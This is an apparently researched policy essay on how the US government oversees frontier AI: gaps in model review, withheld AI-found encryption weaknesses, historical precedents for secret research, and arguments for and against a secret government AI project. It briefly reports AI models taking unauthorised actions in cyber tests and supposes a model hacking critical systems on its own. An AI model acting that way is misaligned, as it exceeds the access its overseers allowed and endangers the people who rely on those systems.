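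### What the review misses

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so it never starts for a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Such models are common, and they matter because companies use their best internal models to do AI research. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of anything public. It also cites reports that a successor to Mythos 5 finished training in late June. Lutnick's letter reportedly named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign employees who had just lost access to those models could have kept using a better one.

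The order does let a developer ask about models "under development", but it is unclear whether that involves any government access or testing, and the leaked instruction to submit models close to launch suggests that it does not. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, O'Brien warns that companies may increasingly keep their strongest models for internal use, either because release is too risky or because the models are so useful for building the next ones. A review of products would then cover fewer and fewer of the most capable models.

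The America First Policy Institute proposes three remedies. The agencies could read the existing framework as covering internal models, the president could require companies to hand over such models as soon as they match or surpass the company's previous best model, or companies could report regularly on what their internal models can do. The first two would close the gap in the government's knowledge by giving the NSA and other agencies early access to models that the public does not know exist, but the public would learn nothing more. The government would learn less from regular reports, but officials could publish a version of them.

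The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. Theo Bearman, who works at the same institute as Rosen and O'Brien, argues that it should also cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the ability to automate AI research. Bearman also says independent evaluators appear to have no role, and doubts that government testers alone can keep up with the number of new models. Even 30 days may be too few, since outside evaluators working with the companies have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time they had.

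### The encryption findings

The main case of classified findings is the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government. This case shows how much the government depends on companies for information.

Two discoveries were mixed up in the public discussion. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the cryptographers explained that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

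The discovery the companies are withholding is about encryption in use today. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It did not name the companies or the affected algorithms.

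People guessed at what they hadn't been told. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online fears that widely used encryption was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. The prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which rely on encryption, plunged. By 5 December officials were trying to calm people, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that nobody needed to hoard food.

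Anthropic's published attack also caused alarm, but independent experts could examine it and say how little it threatened. Nobody outside could do that for the withheld discovery. Publishing that discovery carries a different risk, though, because an attack on encryption that people currently rely on could help criminals and foreign governments before anyone has replaced it. Replacement is slow; Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and federal agencies have until 2035. Withholding the method for a while is therefore reasonable. It is harder to see why the public had to wait until the fourth day for a clear statement of the danger.

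The official record adds a little to the companies' account of close consultation. Clayton issued his own statement on the same day as their joint one, reminding the companies that they had promised in the September accord to act responsibly. The White House circulated both statements. The government therefore helped to shape the disclosure, but neither it nor the companies have said that it ordered anything.

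The more dramatic claims come from VandeHei's report of 6 December, which makes them without naming a source. It says the talks had been going on since the summer and Google had also reported progress, though less of it. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The reported request to pause the work came partly from fear that China would steal it.

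Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Another office could still have made the request, because VandeHei attributed it to the Trump administration. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This may mean that someone had proposed a slowdown to them, but it could have been commentators as easily as officials, so the request remains plausible but unproven.

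Regardless of who requested what, outside cryptographers may now find it harder to repeat the work. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. According to the same statement, encryption earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. Academics make many of those attempts and may have to do so without the best tools, while the companies and the government know where to look. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when British government researchers secretly discovered public-key encryption before academics did.

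## When has secret research run ahead of open research?

Britain's secret work on public-key encryption shows that government researchers can get ahead of academics without anyone outside noticing. Whether they could do so in AI is harder to answer, but there are two much larger precedents. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual comparison, and the US-China commission made it too. Stealth aircraft get less attention, although private contractors developed them. Secret researchers were ahead in each case, by anywhere from a few years to about three decades.

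### The Manhattan Project

The physics behind the atomic bomb began as open research. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939, and ten days later physicists heard it at a conference in Washington, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010). If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might generate power or explode.

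Physicists, not officials, made the first attempt to keep this research secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, but later agreed to go along with his colleagues. In the spring of 1939, they planned for scientists to keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, and for the journals to delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

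Leading American and British physicists agreed not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group had already published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they refused partly because Joliot believed in open science and the group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two little-known refugees. They also feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. Publication continued for about another year. MIRI, an AI safety institute, concludes in *New report* (2015) that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German bomb project. This may have mattered little, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

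A second attempt, in 1940, worked. Journal editors began to send doubtful papers to a committee of scientists, which advised whether to print them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's first public account of the bomb, describes this voluntary scheme as very successful. It helped that most American physicists soon joined the war effort and had fewer papers to submit. According to Weart, American and British scientists kept back three important findings that spring: carbon would work in a reactor, reactors could make plutonium, and it was possible to separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb. Foreign physicists could therefore learn from the journals that a bomb might be possible, but not how to get the material for one.

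The government was slow to fund this research. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million. The work expanded after a decision that December to push it much harder. Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak in mid-1944, less than two years after it had been mostly theoretical. Turnover was high, so the project employed roughly half a million people during the war. It cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

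At most a couple of thousand of those workers were at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Far more built and ran the enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium. No company could have supplied this material, so the government had to pay for a new industry before it could have a weapon.

According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, the Manhattan Project's workforce was comparable in size to the car industry's, yet the public learned about the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Wartime made such secrecy easier. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, notes that Americans generally complied when the Office of Censorship asked them not to reveal certain kinds of military information. A government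 could not count on the same restraint in peacetime.

The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, an official history, dates the first Soviet intelligence about a possible bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the project. Censorship also alerted Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, who noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

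Soviet spies later got inside Los Alamos. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass were there at the same time, and none knew the others were spying. Los Alamos National Laboratory names a fourth spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with almost the same design as the first American one.

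The American lead lasted four years. Without espionage, it probably would have lasted at least 12 to 18 months longer. But even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium, and Wellerstein cites estimates that its project took about 600,000 people.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

The secret discoveries in cryptography needed far fewer people. Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient, and armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of keys they needed. James Ellis worked on this problem at CESG, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits a wartime report from the Bell telephone company with the crucial hint. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and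 then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the speakers would not need to share a secret in advance.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that ordinary written messages could in principle have the same kind of protection. It took until November 1973 for a colleague, Clifford Cocks, to find a practical method:

1. The recipient chooses two very large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret, and sends out only their product, N.
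2. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N, and divides the result by N. The remainder, C, is the coded message. In symbols, C = M^N (mod N).
3. The recipient works out a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Raising C to the power P′ then gives the remainder of M on division by Q. The same calculation with P and Q swapped gives its remainder on division by P, and together the two remainders identify M.

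An eavesdropper can see N and C, but needs P and Q to read the message. Finding them means splitting N into its prime factors, which is extremely difficult when the primes are large enough.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea in 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a practical method, now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of it. The British lead was about six years for the idea but less than three and a half for a working method. The documented lead was even shorter for a third technique, which lets two people agree on a key over an open line. Malcolm Williamson of CESG wrote it up in August 1976, long after first thinking of it, and Diffie and Hellman published their version that November.

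Academics reached the same results as the British researchers without any theft or leak. They also devised another family of schemes that the secret researchers had not anticipated, though these proved weak. GCHQ disclosed its staff's work in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. It had kept the work secret for about twenty years after losing the lead.

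### The attack that IBM kept quiet

A private company, IBM, kept the other big cryptographic secret of the period. The US standards agency now called NIST publicly invited designs for a national cipher in 1973 and again in 1974, as its *Data Encryption Standard* describes. IBM's design became the standard, usually called DES, in 1977. Anyone could read how the cipher worked, but IBM did not explain its design choices.

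The reason was a method of attack now known as differential cryptanalysis, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), which was written by one of the cipher's designers. The attacker has a machine containing the secret key encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. Inside the cipher, the key alters both messages in a pair identically, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The cipher then passes each message through a set of lookup tables. Some differences going into a table make certain differences coming out unusually likely, and the attacker can use these patterns to gradually deduce the key.

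The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to resist it. The attack therefore needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which makes it impractical, but it works much better against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the method secret so that the United States would not lose its advantage over other countries. Academics published it in 1990, sixteen years after IBM knew about it. Coppersmith names only ten developers, who worked with several consultants, so few people had to keep the secret.

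The silence damaged trust in the cipher. Critics suspected that the NSA had built in a "trap door" that let it read messages at will. According to Coppersmith, the unexplained tables made the cipher stronger. However, the NSA's declassified history shows that the agency had also tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Losing eight bits makes a cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key. Because both facts were secret, the critics could not have known that they were right about the key but wrong about the tables.

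This is the closest precedent for the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. It suggests that such secrecy can last a long time, and that outsiders will expect the worst while it does.

### Why restraining academics failed

Once academics were publishing, the NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", according to its own history. It had already missed a good opportunity when the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, let it review Rivest's grant application. The wording was so general that the NSA did not see where the work might lead, and it returned the application without comment.

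In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society organising a symposium at Cornell University, warning that publishing cryptographic research without a licence could violate arms export rules. The letter gave only a home address, but journalists soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

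Hellman took the threat seriously enough to consult Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). On 10 October Hellman presented two students' papers while they stood on stage, because a tenured professor could better survive a court case. The government took no action. The RSA researchers had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

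Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA within days of Meyer's letter, looked for a more official solution. The agency drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic research for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed, but Congress never seriously considered it. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions and withdrew the orders after protests. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules could not constitutionally stop private cryptographers from publishing.

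Inman then tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley and had what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with the faculty until a university official asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. His efforts eventually led to a study group of academics and university administrators, with the NSA's top lawyer as a member. It recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers could refuse.

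By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Its own history presents this as a success. Two years later, Pierce wrote that the scheme had failed because most researchers were ignoring it. Both accounts may be accurate, since a voluntary review can go smoothly with the people who choose to take part. Wallerstein reports that the NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through, and a review that researchers could ignore could not prevent that. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The agency had more lasting influence through research funding and technical standards, which did not require every author to cooperate.

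Voluntary censorship worked for physicists in 1940 but not for cryptographers forty years later. The physicists had proposed it themselves because they were afraid of Hitler. The cryptographers believed that businesses and ordinary people needed their work, and they had free-speech law and much of the press on their side. They also needed so little equipment that the government could not stop them by controlling it.

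Frontier AI companies are probably easier to restrain. There are only a few of them, their executives decide what to publish, and they depend on the government in ways that a tenured professor does not. But even if the government persuades them all to keep a discovery secret, an outsider could make the same discovery and publish it. AI may make that more likely if it lets outsiders do work that used to require rare expertise.

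### Stealth aircraft

Stealth lasted much longer as an American advantage, even though a Soviet scientist had published the theory behind it. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) traces the theory to Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked out how the edges of an object scatter radar waves. Designers can use such calculations to shape an aircraft so that most of the radar signal bounces away from the receiver. The Soviet military was not interested, but engineers at the American company Northrop read the work in translation and began to apply it in the late 1960s. Their research was not even a company secret at first, and the Air Force passed it on to a competitor, Lockheed.

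The Pentagon made stealth research secret in 1977. Its head of research, William Perry, insisted on the strictest secrecy, partly because the NSA urged it. Lockheed developed the F-117 attack aircraft and Northrop the B-2 bomber in special access programmes that only eight members of Congress knew about.

The B-2 became harder to hide as it moved from design to production. Northrop turned a disused car factory near Los Angeles into a secure plant and had to obtain clearances for thousands of new employees. The defence secretary had disclosed the existence of stealth technology in 1980, but the bomber's cost stayed secret, which increasingly annoyed Congress. Legislators forced the release of some figures, and the Air Force showed the aircraft publicly in November 1988. The Pentagon eventually bought about 20 for $44.7 billion, more than $2 billion each.

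The United States kept its lead in stealth after it unveiled the F-117. In 1999, more than ten years after the unveiling, NATO flew over 10,000 strike sorties against Yugoslavia in 78 days and lost two aircraft. Collier attributes the low losses partly to stealth, though one of the two aircraft was an F-117. Russia first flew a stealth fighter in 2010 and China in 2011, about thirty years after the F-117's first flight.

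Secrecy can explain only part of this, since the Soviet Union had the theory first and knew from 1980 that the Americans were using it. The other reason is probably that stealth aircraft are very hard to make. A rival needs the right materials and factories, years of testing and a lot of money, and it cannot get these from a published equation or a photograph of the finished bomber.

### How well the precedents fit AI

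The table compares the three cases with frontier AI. For cryptography, the "rivals" are the academics who made the same discoveries.

| | Manhattan Project | Secret cryptography | Stealth aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the expertise? | Mostly university scientists, whom the government recruited | GCHQ, the NSA and IBM, and later academics | Northrop and Lockheed | A few private companies |
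| Who paid? | US government | British government for GCHQ's work; IBM for its cipher | US government | Mainly investors and customers |
| How much of the equipment was commercial? | Little; the state built its own plants | The work needed almost none | Some, in a converted car factory | Nearly all, including chips and data centres |
| How visible was the work? | The public knew nothing until August 1945; Soviet intelligence knew by 1941 | GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997; IBM's reasons came out in the 1990s | Officials disclosed the technology in 1980 and the bomber in 1988 | Products are public; the best internal models often are not |
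| How fast did rivals catch up? | 4 years | 6 years or less for public-key encryption; 16 for differential cryptanalysis | About 30 years | Usually months |

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a democracy can hide a huge effort from its own citizens for about three years during a world war. But it gives little reason to think a government can hide one from a determined foreign intelligence service, or that a secret AI project would surprise China, for example.

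The Manhattan Project is also a misleading guide to how a secret AI project would begin. In 1942 no company was selling anything like an atomic bomb, so the government could take the lead by hiring the scientists and building the plants. The NSA and GCHQ had a similar advantage in the early 1970s, when few people outside governments were working on codes. An AI project that started from nothing today would be behind several companies that already have the researchers, the chips and paying customers. It would have to surpass them, take them over or hire them.

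To develop stealth, the Pentagon hired experts who stayed in private companies, while the government paid for the work and decided who could know about it. This makes stealth the best precedent for how a secret AI project might work, though the comparison is weaker on incentives. Only the government could buy a stealth bomber, so Northrop gave up no other customers by keeping it secret. An AI company that kept its best model secret would lose sales to customers outside the government and might fall behind competitors that kept selling.

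The cryptographic cases are a much better guide to keeping findings secret than to keeping training secret. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson needed little more than time to think, whereas training a frontier model takes many skilled people and industrial-scale computing. That GCHQ hid three mathematicians' ideas for decades is almost no evidence about whether a government could hide a project of that size. But a new attack on encryption, or a trick that makes training cheaper, might fit into a short paper that only a dozen people have read. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could find them too.

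How long a secret lead lasts also depends on what a rival still has to do after learning the secret. Academics who had worked out public-key encryption needed nothing else to use it. Soviet scientists with the American bomb design still had to produce plutonium, and a country that understood stealth still had to learn to manufacture stealth aircraft. In AI, a rival who learns a better training method still needs the computing power to use it, so keeping the method secret might protect a lead for some time. But a rival who steals a model's weights can skip the training, and the lead from that model could disappear in a day.

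## Why do some people expect a secret government-run AI project, and why do others doubt it?

Some people think the United States will take over frontier AI research, both because advanced AI has military value and because a thief could wipe out a company's lead in a day. A government that relies on that lead may not trust the company to protect it alone. Critics think the government can get most of what it wants without a takeover, or that attempting one would provoke an attack.

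### Who expects a project, and who wants one

The best-known forecast is from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected events to unfold as in early 2020, when American officials played down Covid and then, within weeks, shut the country down and spent trillions of dollars. He predicted that models would keep improving, one of them would do something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own, and the mood in Washington would turn sombre in 2026 or 2027. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

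Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. He presented all this mainly as a prediction, though he also called it the only sane option.

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). It did not predict that the government would start one. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but he was describing the existing race, in which private companies were building the models.

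*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, looks more closely at the practical details of a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially every task. The Harrises spoke to officials from dozens of departments and agencies and concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run one well from day to day.

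The Harrises therefore propose a partnership in which the companies do the research and officials supervise it, especially its security and chain of command. Money is another reason to involve the companies. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Under the proposal, investors would keep paying for more capable models and share the profits from any that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the models under control.

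Officials have since begun to talk about AI in similar terms. On 30 June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, said it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". People who expect a state project can cite that comparison, but the rest of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), supports those who doubt it. Ratcliffe proposed no state project. He described an effort to buy technology faster, saying the CIA had opened an office to deal with companies and made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months.

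### The argument for a takeover

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises share an argument with three premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI will decide which country is militarily dominant.
2. Private companies can't keep it from foreign spies.
3. A government will not leave that much power in private hands.

They conclude that the government will take charge of developing it, or at least should.

The argument requires a strong reading of its first premise, because if AI were merely very useful in war, the Pentagon could buy it from contractors, as it bought stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. Such a short lead might matter because models may soon do AI research themselves. The first country to have such models could use them to build better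 ones, which would build better ones still, so a small lead would quickly grow. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but officials only have to believe it for the argument to work as a prediction about governments.

In support of the second premise, the Harrises write that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. One researcher told them of a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also note that American agencies aren't free to spy on American companies, so Beijing may know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work. This evidence is hard to assess because it comes largely from unnamed insiders and the published version has many redactions. The concern that Washington knows too little is also weaker now that companies have agreed to give the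 government early access to some models.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reports that a security expert told him China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. These are good reasons for official help with security, but they don't show that the government needs to run the research. Northrop, for example, built the B-2 in its own plant under Pentagon secrecy rules. A government project wouldn't be safe from theft either, since Soviet spies got into Los Alamos.

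The third premise is about who should command a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner compares leaving it to company executives with giving them "the nuclear button". Gibbons, who thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, finds this part of the comparison helpful, because the heads of AI companies make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. However, Gibbons points out that an American president can also order a nuclear launch alone. A government takeover would therefore transfer the power but might still leave it with one person.

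Aschenbrenner responds that elections, courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a serious argument for government control, but it is weaker if the programme is secret, because voters and most judges can't restrain one they don't know about.

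The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some evidence of what officials will tolerate, as opposed to what they should tolerate. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because competitors were willing to supply it instead. If a single company were far ahead, officials would have fewer alternatives to taking control of it.

### How much would such a project hide?

The people who make this argument mostly don't predict a project whose existence is hidden. Congress would have to approve the trillions of dollars in Aschenbrenner's scenario, and a merger of the leading companies or a coalition of democracies would be hard to miss. The Commission made its recommendation in a public report. The Harrises want public oversight and democratic accountability, and later a way to give ordinary Americans access to what the project develops.

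They want to hide the weights, the methods and site details. The Harrises worry, for example, that freedom of information requests or careless municipal records could reveal weaknesses in a data centre's security. If their side is right, the most likely result is a publicly acknowledged project with secret contents. Someone who expects the government to conceal the whole project needs a further reason, and the best available one is the fear of sabotage.

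### The threat of sabotage

The best-known argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with a country that is losing the AI race. If the leader builds a superintelligence and controls it, the leader can threaten every other country's survival. If the leader loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The losing country therefore has a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, by hacking it or attacking its data centres. Since each country can expect this from the others, none should make an aggressive bid for dominance, such as an openly announced Manhattan Project for AI.

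Former special forces soldiers who visited a large data centre with the Harrises thought they could disable it for $20,000 to $30,000. The facility had cost about $2 billion, and its head of security said repairs would take at least six months. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that a state project would risk sabotage, but argues that China would be just as likely to sabotage a private company that was close to superintelligence. If so, the threat is a reason to protect data centres whoever owns them. But this argument probably underrates how much a rival's judgement depends on what it thinks the work is for. A company that sells chatbots can plausibly say it is building a better one, but a government can't plausibly say that about a project its officials have compared to the atomic bomb.

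*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the whole approach of great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI, and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine what the doctrine would mean for policy. RAND is a research institute that has advised the US military since the early Cold War.

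A government might instead hide its project so that rivals wouldn't know what to sabotage. That would help only while the secret held, and the Manhattan Project failed to stay hidden from Soviet intelligence. A rival that discovered a hidden project might also assume the worst about its purpose, which would make the discovery more dangerous.

### Control without ownership

A different objection is that the government doesn't need a secret AI project. Officials mainly want early access to new models, versions that run on classified networks, better security and some power over who else gets the technology. They can pursue each separately through contracts, export rules, inspections or seats on a company's board, and add stronger measures if they become more worried. In an extreme case, they could require permission for large training runs. This gradual process is called soft nationalisation,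 and those who expect it see a full takeover as a last resort.

A full takeover would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Wong and Shroff also describe this obstacle in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI* (The Atlantic). AI is part of nearly everything that Google and Meta do, so separating their research teams from the rest of the business would be difficult. A single national project would also end the competition between companies that helped put the United States ahead. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the ability to develop new models is mostly inside the companies. He thinks government overreach would slow innovation and make foreigners trust American technology less.

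The events of 2026 support much of this. The commerce secretary got Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with only a letter, and the Pentagon used contracts alone to get several companies' models onto its secret networks. But parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, so soft control didn't give officials everything they wanted. An agency with its own frontier model would not have had that problem. Avoiding such dependence on companies is probably the best reason an official could give for going beyond soft control.

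The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner would count a joint venture held together by defence contracts as a government project, while someone else could call it soft nationalisation. A clearer test is whether the companies still compete with each other and decide for themselves what to build. As long as they do, the government influences frontier research but has no project of its own.

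### Keeping the options open

A 2026 RAND strategy paper on superintelligence mainly advises against committing to one path while so much is unknown, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (2026). The paper calls this approach "Freedom of Action". The government would spend money now on finding out what domestic and foreign AI systems can do, on technology for verifying international agreements, and on emergency plans.

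The paper sets out seven strategies, from a worldwide halt on AI development above a certain level of capability to leaving safety to the market. In one, "dominance", the United States leads the development of AI and suppresses everyone else's. This strategy is the closest to what the Commission asked for, though private companies could build the AI. As Clark summarises it, going it alone may make sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States judges that it can stay dominant. RAND lists the possibility of gaining such an advantage among five large uncertainties, while Aschenbrenner considers the question nearly settled.

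Two other RAND papers argue more directly against a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives countries into an all-out race. They would rather make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI weapons. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon rather than a sprint to one decisive invention, and argues that success depends on how widely a country spreads the use of AI. A secret project would be a poor way to compete on those terms, since it would keep the best model from most of the people who could use it.

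None of this rules out a secret project. A government that followed RAND's advice would know more about frontier AI and have plans ready, so it could start a project faster if it changed its mind.

### Executives and the politics of public ownership

Company leaders began to discuss nationalisation openly in 2026. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long felt "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. Altman was also privately suggesting to officials that the government take a stake in AI companies.

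Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, sounded more certain. "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized," he said of other business leaders in June. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Karp blamed executives who boast about replacing their workers with AI. In March, Karp had also warned against antagonising the military. Neither Karp nor Altman gave a probability. Their remarks show that executives take the possibility seriously, but Karp was also trying to change his peers' behaviour, which gave him a reason to make a frightening prediction.

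Most politicians and writers who want public ownership of AI companies have reasons unrelated to secrecy. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and give them votes and seats on company boards. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Cato Institute estimated that his administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned that nationalisation would speed up the fusion of companies and government (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

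Others went further than Bernie Sanders. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating the companies in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state.

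A secret project would defeat the purpose of these public ownership plans, because citizens can't direct or share in something they aren't allowed to know about. So support for the plans shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of a classified takeover by much. But public ownership could make a takeover easier, because a government that owned half of a company's shares would face less resistance if a later president wanted to bring the company's research under secrecy rules.

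### How the 2024 forecast has held up

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared the predictions in *Situational Awareness* with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, had supporting evidence or were on track, but most of the political ones had not come true. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to start a project. Export controls had loosened.

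Several of the warning signs that Aschenbrenner expected have since appeared, including the models' unauthorised actions in cyber tests and the encryption findings. Over the same months, the government relied on its voluntary review, temporary export controls and the September accord. By early December 2026, it had not announced a merger or a national research site.

Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't failed, because 2027 and 2028 are still to come. But he expected fear to lead quickly to a government project, and so far it has led to rules and agreements. That is modest evidence for soft nationalisation, but much weaker evidence against a small black project, which would not need a merger or a vote for trillions of dollars.

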